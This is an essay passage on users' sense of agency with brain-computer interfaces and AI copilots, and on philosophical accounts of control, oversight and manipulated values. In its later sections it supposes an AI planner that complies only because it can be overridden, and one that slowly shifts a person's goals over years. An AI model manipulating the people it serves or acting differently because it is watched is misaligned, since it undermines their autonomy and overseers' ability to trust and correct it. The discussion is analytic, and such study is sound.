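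The researchers then interfered with the cursor. In a first study, with eight people, they delayed its movements by up to 3.75 seconds and reversed its direction in half of the trials. In a second study, with the other seven, they used mostly shorter delays. In some trials of both studies, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the participant's brain activity.

| What the cursor did | "Yes" answers |
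|---|---|
| Followed the decoded signal without added delay | 84% |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved the opposite way, at various delays | 20–34% |
| Moved at random | 39% on average |

Participants did much the same thing in every condition, but the cursor moved differently. In the first study, the software decoded the intended direction correctly about 77 percent of the time, and delaying or reversing the cursor did not significantly change this. Participants became more likely to say yes than no once the cursor moved in the arrow's direction roughly 62 to 68 percent of the time, whether it was following their brain signals, moving against them or moving independently of them. After Evans and colleagues accounted for the cursor's movements, the quality of participants' brain signals explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation in their answers.

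Strangely, this means that when the cursor is reversed, participants with less accurate signals will probably be more likely to report being in control. Suppose one participant's signals are correct 80 percent of the time. The reversed cursor then goes the right way only 20 percent of the time, and the participant will probably deny having controlled it. If another participant's signals are correct only 30 percent of the time, the reversed cursor goes the right way 70 percent of the time, and that participant will probably report being in control.

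The participants were beginners, and Evans and colleagues suggest that the brain's own predictions may matter more in skilled users. Scalp recordings are also slow and noisy. Delays of under a second did not change the participants' answers, whereas a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency over ordinary hand movements.

The feeling of agency is more reliable when nobody tampers with the feedback. Caspar and colleagues had people imagine a movement to make a robotic hand press a key. Those with less control over the hand felt less agency. The lack of sensation from muscles and skin did not seem to reduce the feeling. In ordinary use, good signals and good results go together, so a person who judges by results will usually be right about the signals too.

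### A paralysed man's own hand

Experiments with a screen cursor leave out the feeling of a moving limb. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) included this feeling by working with a man whose spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. An implant in his motor cortex recorded his attempts to open or close his right hand or to bend or straighten the thumb. Software identified which of the four movements he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to carry it out.

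A screen hid his hand and displayed a virtual one in the same place. The researchers could make either hand perform the opposite of the decoded movement, so what he felt sometimes did not match what he saw. After each trial they asked him whether he had generated the movement.

| Hand he felt | Hand he saw | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Matched | 100% |
| Matched | Opposite | 68.9% |
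| Opposite | Matched | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

When the seen and felt movements matched, this feedback determined whether participants felt they had caused the action. When the two conflicted, the felt movement had somewhat more influence than the seen one. Vision may therefore have dominated in the cursor experiment only because participants had no other feedback.

None of his answers in the mixed trials was clearly a mistake. Each time, his attempt triggered a movement, but one of the two hands did the opposite of what he was attempting.

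Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) went back to these mixed trials in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* to find out why he said yes to some and no to others. Which of the two hands matched explained only about 2 percent of the variation in his answers. A rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex predicted them better. He tended to say yes if the rhythm was near one point of its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved, and no if it was near the opposite point. The strength of the rhythm made no difference. Nor did the overall firing rate of the neurons before the movement, which counts against the simple explanation that he said yes when he had tried harder.

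The same man also did a version of the clock task. He judged that movements he had intended happened about 498 milliseconds earlier than they did, and that movements the machine had set off at random happened about 384 milliseconds earlier. The intended movements that he placed earliest tended to begin at the point in the cycle that had gone with a yes. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that when they disabled the muscle stimulation, so that he intended a movement but his hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when his hand moved. His report of when he had decided to move therefore depended partly on what happened afterward.

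Bertoni and colleagues then tested 30 healthy volunteers, who watched a virtual hand close and rated from 1 to 9 how far they had caused it. In two thirds of the trials, without the volunteers' knowledge, the interface was a sham and they had no control over the hand. Some of its movements still felt more like theirs than others, and the timing of a similar rhythm in their motor areas predicted which. Nobody has yet changed the rhythm to see whether the feeling changes with it, so the rhythm may only accompany whatever produces the feeling.

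### What users say in interviews

Experiments last a few hours, but some people live with these devices for months. For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine people who had tried brain-computer interfaces, two of them with implants. Those who got a device to work felt that they were the ones acting, mainly because it usually did what they wanted. Walter, who wore an electrode cap, estimated that his commands worked 95 percent of the time, and he felt that he was the active one even when they failed.

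Walter and Nicole disagreed about what was to blame for errors. Walter was cross with himself for not concentrating. Nicole, who moved a robotic arm through an implant, said the fault usually lay in the training, the hardware or the software, because her brain "was doing what it was supposed to do". *Consent in flux* cites these interviews as evidence that users blame themselves for the machine's errors, and takes this as a sign that the device has come to feel like part of them. That fits Walter but not Nicole, who said that the robotic arm had become her arm yet did not usually blame herself for errors. Kögel and colleagues themselves mention an "illusion of control", in which people take credit for successes and disown failures.

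Another device only gave warnings. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with severe epilepsy who had taken part in the first human trial of an implant that predicts seizures. The implant learned the patterns in each patient's brain activity and sent its forecast to a hand-held display, so that the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

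Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. Patient 6, who described the strongest effect, said the device was "like an alien at first" but in the end "it became me", and she felt able to do anything with it. Patient 4 ignored the signals. Patient 3's display was always beeping and red. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending she didn't have it, but now she felt ill all the time. She became depressed and felt she had no control over what she was going to do.

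The implant could not move a muscle or prevent a decision in any of these six people, so if control means making the final decision, they all had the same amount. Their reports make more sense as descriptions of what they could achieve. Patient 6 could take a bath or bake without fearing a seizure, which is a real gain in control, while a warning that never stops doesn't help anyone plan a day. But Gilbert and colleagues caution that such accounts can't show whether the patient's impression is accurate, and they suspect that Patient 6's sense that nothing could stop her was a distorted view of her abilities.

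### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation affects behaviour at an earlier stage. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, where they deliver electrical pulses to treat Parkinson's disease or, more experimentally, severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The pulses can alter the moods and urges that intentions come from, but they don't carry intentions out. A patient whose stimulator has made them more impulsive may buy a motorcycle as they intended and feel entirely like the author of that action. That feeling doesn't settle whether the wish for a motorcycle was the patient's own.

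Some patients do notice a change in themselves. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) traces the debate over such changes to three interview studies from the early 2000s, in which some Parkinson's patients said that they no longer recognised themselves or no longer felt like themselves. Many ethicists have since written about these remarks. Frederic Gilbert, who led the seizure-warning interviews, and his colleagues have argued that the discussion went beyond the evidence on how often such changes happen and whether the stimulation causes them.

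The mix of publications supports this complaint. In *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten years of writing on the ethics of brain stimulation and similar treatments. Of the 77 texts, 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews, ten were interview studies, and two reported original quantitative data. These figures somewhat exaggerate the shortage of empirical studies, because a search for discussions of ethics was bound to find opinions. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists more interview studies, including one with 52 Parkinson's patients about how much control they wanted over their stimulators.

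Even good interviews leave the cause of a reported change uncertain. Parkinson's disease and adjustments to medication can both change people. Some patients also struggle with what clinicians call the burden of normality, the difficulty of living without an illness that had organised their lives. Interviewing people before and after the operation helps a little. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises a 2020 study by Thomson that did this with 11 patients and their carers. The study found that personality changes were most pronounced where the disease had progressed. For some patients, the treatment brought back the person they had been before the illness. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* used the same design with six patients and five carers. Patients who benefited felt reconnected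 with their earlier selves, though still far from the people they wanted to be.

Families may see the changes differently from patients. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman treated for severe Tourette's syndrome who preferred her new and "more normal" self, while her relatives worried that her political and religious views had changed. Patients often describe relief where their families miss familiar traits. Neither can simply overrule the other. The patient knows what the change feels like but may find nothing wrong if their standards have shifted along with their moods, while the relatives remember the patient's old standards.

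Part of the dispute is about what words mean. Pugh points out that writers on both sides conflate personality, identity, autonomy and several other ideas. A patient who says "I'm a different person" hardly ever means that the earlier person no longer exists. They may mean that the change doesn't fit the story they tell about their life, and they can feel that way while fully in control of their actions.

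### Devices that adjust themselves

A patient whose stimulator runs at fixed settings can compare their mood before and after the settings are changed. If their mood shifts the week after a clinic visit, they can suspect the new setting. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that findings about such devices apply to closed-loop ones, which respond to the brain activity they measure. If a device changes its output many times a day, when the patient's mood is already changing, the patient can't make that before-and-after comparison.

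Devices that read intentions raise a similar problem. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* notes that rehabilitation systems typically detect 70 to 90 percent of imagined movements, so when one goes undetected, patients can't tell whether they imagined it badly or the system missed it. If the software also retrains itself between sessions, patients whose results improve won't know whether the improvement came from them or from the software.

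The newest systems also help to finish the action. At the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers combined scalp recordings with a camera-based AI that works out what the user is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* calls the aim "shared autonomy". With the AI's help, a paralysed participant controlled a cursor 3.9 times as well, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The participant could also move coloured blocks with a robotic arm, which was impossible without the AI.

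Suppose a user's own signals would send the cursor the right way 55 percent of the time, which is too little for most people to feel in control. If an AI that guesses the target raises this to 85 percent, the cursor experiment suggests that the user will probably feel in control, even though their signals are no better.

Studies of assistance mostly suggest that it can increase users' sense of agency. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* reports that help can have this effect when it improves people's performance with an unpredictable system, even if they know they are being helped. It may not do so for people who already felt firmly in control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), 30 healthy people used brain signals, eye movements or both to direct robots in a simulated kitchen. In the first mode they steered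 the robot and chose each action, in the second the robot navigated by itself, and in the third they only picked a food or drink and the robot did the rest. Participants reported the least agency in the first mode, where they had the most to do. Earlier work had found that automation reduces the sense of agency, and the kitchen result may be due in large part to the frustration of steering with noisy brain signals.

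Those users were not necessarily deceived. Someone who picks a drink and gets it has set the goal, much as someone sets a thermostat, and may care little about the robot's route. But Singularity Hub's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) quotes Mark Cook, a neurologist who worked on the seizure-warning trial, as warning that AI "could override or misinterpret user intent". A user who wants the red block will notice if the arm picks up the blue one, but the risk is greater when the intention is vague. For instance, a Neuralink user writing with Grok's help may find that several quite different drafts all seem right.

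Little research so far applies to such cases. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* observes that experiments have concentrated on movements and their effects, and proposes studying agency over decisions as well. The cursor experiment did not test agency over decisions, because the researchers used an arrow to tell participants where to send the cursor. Participants felt in control when it went there.

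### Errors in both directions

The cursor experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the feeling proves. People said yes in 84 percent of trials when the cursor followed them promptly and in 39 percent when it moved at random. Suppose an observer thinks the two cases equally likely beforehand. After a yes, the chance that the person was really in control is

0.84 / (0.84 + 0.39) = 0.68,

and after a no it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.61) = 0.21. The answer is therefore worth having, but about a third of the people who said yes would be wrong. The average also hides large differences. Some participants almost never claimed the random cursor, while others claimed it most of the time.

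It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, in which people disown movements they caused. With a delay of 3.75 seconds, participants disowned 42 percent of the movements, although the cursor was still following their signals. The reversed cursor is a less clear example, because their signals influenced it as much as before, but they were right that it wasn't doing what they wanted.

A feeling of authorship is therefore better evidence that the outcome suited the person than that the person produced it. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to keep using a robotic arm. But someone asking whose goals govern the user and machine together most needs to know whether the machine would have done the same thing whatever the user intended, and the feeling doesn't settle that. The sham trials suggest a way to check. With the user's consent, the makers of an AI copilot could occasionally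 replace the user's brain signals with a recording from someone else. If the cursor still reached the target just as often, the user's signals had not been steering it, even if the user felt they were.

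## Guidance control and the power to do otherwise

Replacing a user's brain signals with a recording shows whether the cursor would have reached the target anyway. But suppose an AI copilot takes over only when the cursor goes off course. It would take over during the test and the cursor would still reach the target, even though in ordinary use the user would have steered it there without help. So a component can steer a composite even when the result would have been the same whatever that component wanted.

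The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a similar case in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, and the instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have made the car turn right exactly as it did. Sally has guidance control, because the turn comes from her own steering. She lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else. In Fischer's terms (*Responsibility and Self-Expression*, 1999), she controls the car but has no control *over* it. Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

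### Frankfurt's argument

The distinction rests on an argument by Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to show his hand. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

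1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it.
2. Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
3. If Black had not been there, Jones would have been responsible.
4. A fact that plays no part in explaining an action makes no difference to the person's responsibility for it.
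5. Jones is therefore responsible although he could not have done otherwise, and the principle is false.

Frankfurt thinks the principle seems true because of cases like hypnosis, in which the same thing removes the alternatives and causes the action. He would excuse people only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise.

Robert Kane and David Widerker asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Black needs some earlier sign, such as a twitch in Jones's face. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then something settled the decision before Jones made it, and anyone who thinks that this rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the twitch does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after it, so he had an alternative. Either way, the example does not show a person who is clearly responsible and has no alternative.

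The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a reply by Derk Pereboom in which Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might not. Nothing determines whether one will occur. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe claim the deduction if such a reason occurred to him. None does, and Joe claims the deduction. No sign guaranteed his decision, since a moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment. But he could not have decided against the deduction without first setting off the device.

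Joe could at least have thought of the reason. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that responsibility can depend on them. If Joe would not be responsible without any alternative, it is hard to see how the fact that a machine might have made the choice for him could make him responsible. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (2025) raises a new difficulty for cases like Joe's.

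The dispute matters less for composite agents. The instructor doesn't have to predict Sally's decision, because he can seize control once she begins to turn the wheel. She could have decided to go left and tried to, but she couldn't have made the car go left. The question of who governs the composite is about the car's path, so we can use the distinction without knowing whether anyone is responsible for a decision they could not avoid.

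### What guidance control requires

According to *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997), an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is a way of arriving at an action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it is responsive, we keep the mechanism the same and change the reasons. Black's intervention would be a different mechanism, so we leave it out of the test.

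Responsiveness comes in degrees. Suppose a man refuses to spend any of his savings:

- His mechanism is **weakly** responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which he would have a reason to spend and would spend for that reason.
- It is **strongly** responsive if he would spend whenever he had sufficient reason to.
- It is **moderately** responsive if he recognises reasons in a coherent pattern and would act on at least one of them.

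Weak responsiveness is too lenient a condition, because it would include a man who would pay to mend a small leak but saw no reason to mend a large one. Strong responsiveness is too strict, because it would excuse someone who knows that the roof needs mending but can't be bothered to mend it.

Even the moderate standard may require too little ability to act on reasons. Fischer defends it by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can act on one reason can act on others. But a person with severe agoraphobia might leave the house if it were on fire and still be unable to go out to help a neighbour. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) acknowledges that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory and says he could give it up if necessary.

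The mechanism must also be the agent's own. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see that their decisions affect the world, they accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and they base these beliefs on evidence. This condition is meant to exclude people whose reasoning comes from secret manipulation.

For results outside the agent's body, Fischer adds that the result must depend on how the agent moves, setting aside any intervention that did not happen. If Sally had steered left and the instructor had not intervened, the car would have gone left, so she guided it. If her wheel had been a toy and the instructor had been driving all along, the car would have gone right however she turned it. The copilot test needs the same correction. If the copilot never took over in ordinary use, researchers should switch off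 its ability to take over before they replace the user's signals. The cursor will then miss if the user's signals were steering it.

### Guiding and overriding

Suppose the planner in the savings pair now sets the rate by itself, but the person can change it to any figure at any time. This is a stronger power than a veto, which helps little when the default is bad. Suppose also that this planner's ideal happens to be 30 percent, the same as the person's. The planner chooses 30, and the person never changes it. The planner guides the pair, while the person has regulative control.

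There is a good case that the person's goals govern. If the planner's ideal rose to 60, the person would put the rate back to 30. If the person's ideal fell to 20, the rate would fall to 20 whatever the planner wanted. The person's ideal is therefore the better guide to next year's rate.

The car example suggests the opposite answer. Suppose Sally turns right to get to a bakery, and the instructor would have forced the turn if she hadn't, because he wants her to practise on a certain hill. She slows down to look for the shop and stops when she sees it. The drive would have been the same without the instructor, but without Sally the car would have gone up the hill. The instructor got the turn he wanted, but the car was on its way to the bakery, and his power to force the turn explains nothing about the trip.

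Fischer quotes Keith Wyma's memory of first riding a bicycle without training wheels. Wyma's father ran beside him with his arms around him, ready to hold him but not doing so. Wyma wondered whether he had really ridden by himself, and concluded that he had, because he could have faltered and didn't. On Fischer's account, it would be enough that Wyma was the one riding.

Guidance control seems the better test of which goals a composite is pursuing now, while regulative control seems better for telling which goals it would pursue if its components came to disagree. But Frankfurt's argument favours guidance only when the power to override doesn't affect what happens. In his example, Black meets this condition because he stays hidden. A planner, however, will usually know that the person can change the rate, and may choose with that in mind.

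Frankfurt discusses three men who have each already decided to do something when someone threatens them with a terrible penalty unless they do it. The first is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear. The third would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision. Only the second man escapes responsibility for what he does.

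Three planners could likewise choose 30 percent. The first ignores the override. The second prefers 100 but expects the person to correct any figure other than 30. The third knows it would have to give way to the person but thinks 30 is best anyway. Their records would be identical, but the second planner pursues the person's ideal because of the override, so in that case the person's goals govern even though the person never intervenes. To tell the planners apart, we would have to find out what each would choose if it believed nobody could override it.

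An override, like any formal authority, is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Black is "an excellent judge of such things" and the instructor can see the road, but the person may be unable to tell that a rate of 45 percent is too high.

Having an override can make someone responsible for not using it. Fischer discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire to stop a forest fire. If the ranger's matches were wet, the ranger is responsible for not trying, but not for the fire's spread. If the matches were dry and a hidden neurologist would have prevented any change of mind, the ranger seems responsible for the spread. Similarly, a person who knowingly leaves in place a harmful rate they didn't choose may be responsible for it if the override switch works, but not if someone has cut the wire.

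### Reasoning that runs through both components

Often neither component alone guides the pair. Suppose the person lists what matters to them each January, and the planner turns the list into a savings rate. In February the person's child falls ill. The person sees a reason to save less, and the planner would cut the rate if it had this information, but it won't get a new list until next January. The pair doesn't respond to reasons, even though each component does. Conversely, a person who can't do the sums and a planner that has no information about why illness matters could respond well together if they exchanged messages every day.

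It is hard to say whose mechanism this is. Fischer admits he has no explicit rule for telling one mechanism from another, and the ownership condition does not divide a shared one into parts. The person can take responsibility for all of it, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. The planner could take responsibility only if it understood that others might fairly blame it; otherwise, the mechanism belongs to the person alone.

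Unlike the planner, a coin has no goals. If the planner gives some weight to its own goal of a higher rate, the person owns a mechanism that partly serves the planner. Ownership also depends on how people see themselves. People who credit themselves with an AI layer's ideas, as Tim Urban predicted they would, may come closer to owning the reasoning, but the reasoning still serves the same goals.

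### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but policymakers and designers had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one by adapting guidance control. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and set two conditions:

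- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it should change its behaviour if children are near the target.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Good results are not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

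Tracing can fail even when people have all the necessary understanding between them, if no single person meets both parts of the condition. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

This account gives little weight to the power to intervene alone. A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but may know too little to control anything. A system could also be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to research, where scientists must be able to understand a model's behaviour by the standards of their own discipline.

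The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. The reasons may belong to a designer, a legislator or a commander, and they may be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, the weapon is still under meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also notes that tracking is not value neutral.

Herman Veluwenkamp's criticism goes further. He argues that the system should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, not just considerations that motivate someone. But some of those reasons may apply to everybody. If a car brakes for a child, it responds to a reason that the driver, the manufacturer and any passer-by all share, so we can't tell from its braking whose reasons it tracks.

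In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's roles. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, although mentoring is one of her main commitments. The agent responds to proximal reasons, which concern a single action, but not to distal ones, such as her long-term plans and values.

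She can't check every message without losing the benefit of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand. It would state the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She would later inspect the agent's work as a whole and revise the agenda. Because she could have taken precautions, she would have to answer for what the agent did even if she was not at fault. Her agenda would shape the agent's ordinary choices, and she would step in only where the agenda called for it.

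Roles help to identify who must answer for the agent, but they are less useful for finding out whose goals govern it, because a role can give people reasons they don't care about. Suppose the head of the group dislikes supervising students and would gladly stop. An agent that faithfully tracked the reasons of her role would fill her week with supervision meetings. The agent could satisfy the tracking condition on this reading, and she could understand it and accept responsibility for it, even though it pursued the university's goals instead of hers.

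## Manipulated goals and the history of an agent's values

The head of the research group could have noticed that she disliked the weeks her agent planned, but not if the agent had first brought her to love supervising students. Suppose the savings planner has similarly moved the person's ideal rate from 30 percent to 100 over several years. The person can set any rate, and chooses 100. By all four tests, the person's goals govern the pair, even though the planner now gets exactly the rate it aimed for from the start. The person sets the goal and can block any other rate, and if the two ideals differed again, the rate would follow the person's.

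Philosophers have approached this problem mainly by asking whether people who act on implanted values are morally responsible. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019) gives a mild example, adapted from Alfred Mele. Beth is a talented student with friends and hobbies, but her professor wants her only to study. When persuasion fails, the professor has neuroscientists secretly change Beth's values. To her surprise, she would now rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides, stays at home and offends her friends. Many people think she doesn't deserve her friends' blame.

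### Professor Plum and Ernie

Stories about manipulated agents play a large part in the debate about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people could be responsible for their actions even if determinism were true. Critics of compatibilism start with a victim of manipulation who seems not to be responsible, and then argue that everyone in a deterministic world is in the same position.

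Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases, which De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, summarise. In each, Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to reason, which makes his reasoning so egoistic that he decides to kill White.
2. Plum's manipulators programmed him in advance to behave as they intended.
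3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum came to have these tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

In all four cases, Plum responds to reasons and approves of the desires he acts on, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. Pereboom's first premise is that Plum is not responsible in case 1. His second is that no difference between one case and the next matters to responsibility. It follows that Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for this is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case. If determinism is true, such factors determine everyone's decisions.

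Mele's zygote argument needs only one case. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she creates a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. The argument runs:

1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does to bring about the event.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from anyone else in a deterministic world.
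3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Nobody interferes with Ernie after his conception, which makes the second premise harder to deny than it is for Beth.

### Two ways to reply

Michael McKenna accepts the second premise of such arguments and uses it against the first. He would begin with Pereboom's case 4, which involves an ordinary person in a deterministic world. An open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that this person is responsible, and so should be undecided. If no difference between the cases matters, the inquirer should also be undecided about case 1. McKenna adds that new parents and religious converts sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for what they do. He has also suggested that victims of manipulation are fully responsible for their later actions, but not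 for the character they act from.

John Martin Fischer has a similar view of Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011). He thinks that if an ordinary couple conceived a child intending him to do a specific thing 30 years later, their plan would be irrelevant to whether he was responsible for doing it.

Other compatibilists agree that the victims are not responsible but point to a difference between them and everyone else. On one view, the difference is that another agent intended the result. But Natalie, a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values because of a freak electromagnetic storm, seems no more responsible than someone whom psychologists had changed in the same way. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes another view, on which the difference is that the change bypassed the victim's capacities for control over her mental life. This covers Natalie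 but not Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana created him as a zygote.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues for a more basic difference. When someone directly manipulates an agent, the causes of the action pass through the manipulator in the wrong way, so the action isn't an exercise of the victim's own agency. This seems plausible when neuroscientists press a button moments before a decision, but less so for the savings planner, whose suggestions work only if the person thinks about them and agrees.

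Stephen Kearns offers compatibilists a dilemma to use against the argument. If the manipulation is what removes Plum's responsibility, then Plum differs from ordinary people. If it isn't, the argument should work equally well without a manipulator, and Kearns thinks it doesn't. Determinism also doesn't seem to be what troubles people about these stories. Mele describes a manipulated killer who, until the last moment, could kill either of two people or pass out instead, and many people still don't hold her responsible.

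We can set determinism aside for composite agents because, if it is true, it applies to every component alike, so we can't use it to identify which one governs. The claim that no difference between the cases matters is also much weaker here, because what Plum does in case 1 depends on what the neuroscientists want, while in case 4 nobody's wishes play that role. Natalie's new values may not be her own in any deep sense, but a storm has no goals, so no other agent's goals govern her.

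Diana is harder to place. The test of who can still make corrections would suggest that she doesn't govern Ernie if she never intervenes again, but she foresaw everything, so she had nothing to correct. A savings planner can't predict the effects of a single intervention over 30 years of someone's life. For the person to end up at 100, it has to keep monitoring and adjusting, and we can check whether it is doing so.

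### Does the past matter?

On structural accounts of autonomy, or self-government, whether an agent is autonomous depends only on how its attitudes fit together at the time of action. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for acting on a desire if they are wholeheartedly behind it and it fits in with the rest of their attitudes. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) quotes Frankfurt's remark that "it really does not matter how he got that way". On historical accounts, how the agent came to have those attitudes does matter.

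Mele designed the original story of Beth to test structural and historical accounts of self-government. The manipulators give Beth the values of Ann, an exceptionally hard-working colleague who developed her devotion to work in the ordinary way. Afterwards Ann and Beth care about the same things and are equally content to do so. A structural account therefore implies that either both women govern themselves or neither does, while a historical account allows that only Ann does.

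Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends the structural side with a version of the case in which Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real. That seems right about what the injured person faces. But Beth could bear real ill will and still be doing what her manipulators wanted, so the argument doesn't establish whose goals she is carrying out.

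Structural accounts also have trouble identifying which of an agent's attitudes are the agent's own. On the best-known version, a desire is the agent's own if the agent has a second-order desire to be moved by it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that manipulation or oppression can taint the second-order desire just as easily, and a third-order desire used to test it would raise the same problem. Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. On this account, her wish to be obedient takes precedence, although her reluctance to do the dishes seems more her own.

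Historical accounts differ in what they require of an agent's past. John Christman's conditions, which Mele quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), concern how a desire developed. The person must not have resisted its development, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth fails these conditions because she had already rejected the professor's attempts at persuasion and would presumably have resisted the neuroscientists.

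Mele's own condition is narrower. It says that someone is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

- Until the manipulation, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- The person was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, without the person's consent, suddenly and radically changed them.
- The new values leave the person unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values.

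One of Mele's characters, Sally, fits this description. She goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth, wakes up with the values of a man who enjoys killing, and murders a neighbour that afternoon. Cyr's Beth may not fit it, because a well-rounded student could easily have wanted to stay in and study one weekend. Even if she doesn't, it doesn't follow that she is responsible, because Mele's condition identifies only some of the people who aren't.

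Mele words his condition this cautiously because of "instant agents", who have no past at all. One of them, Athena, comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can discard any of them at will. If responsibility required a certain kind of past, she could not be responsible for her first action. Mele's condition rules out responsibility only for people with the wrong kind of past, so it leaves open whether she could be. He isn't sure that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's view, a being created this way would not yet have any thoughts. Mele therefore also imagines technicians who grow a cloned body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it the psychology of a normal adult for the one minute it has to live. He is undecided whether this person would be responsible for a decision made in that minute.

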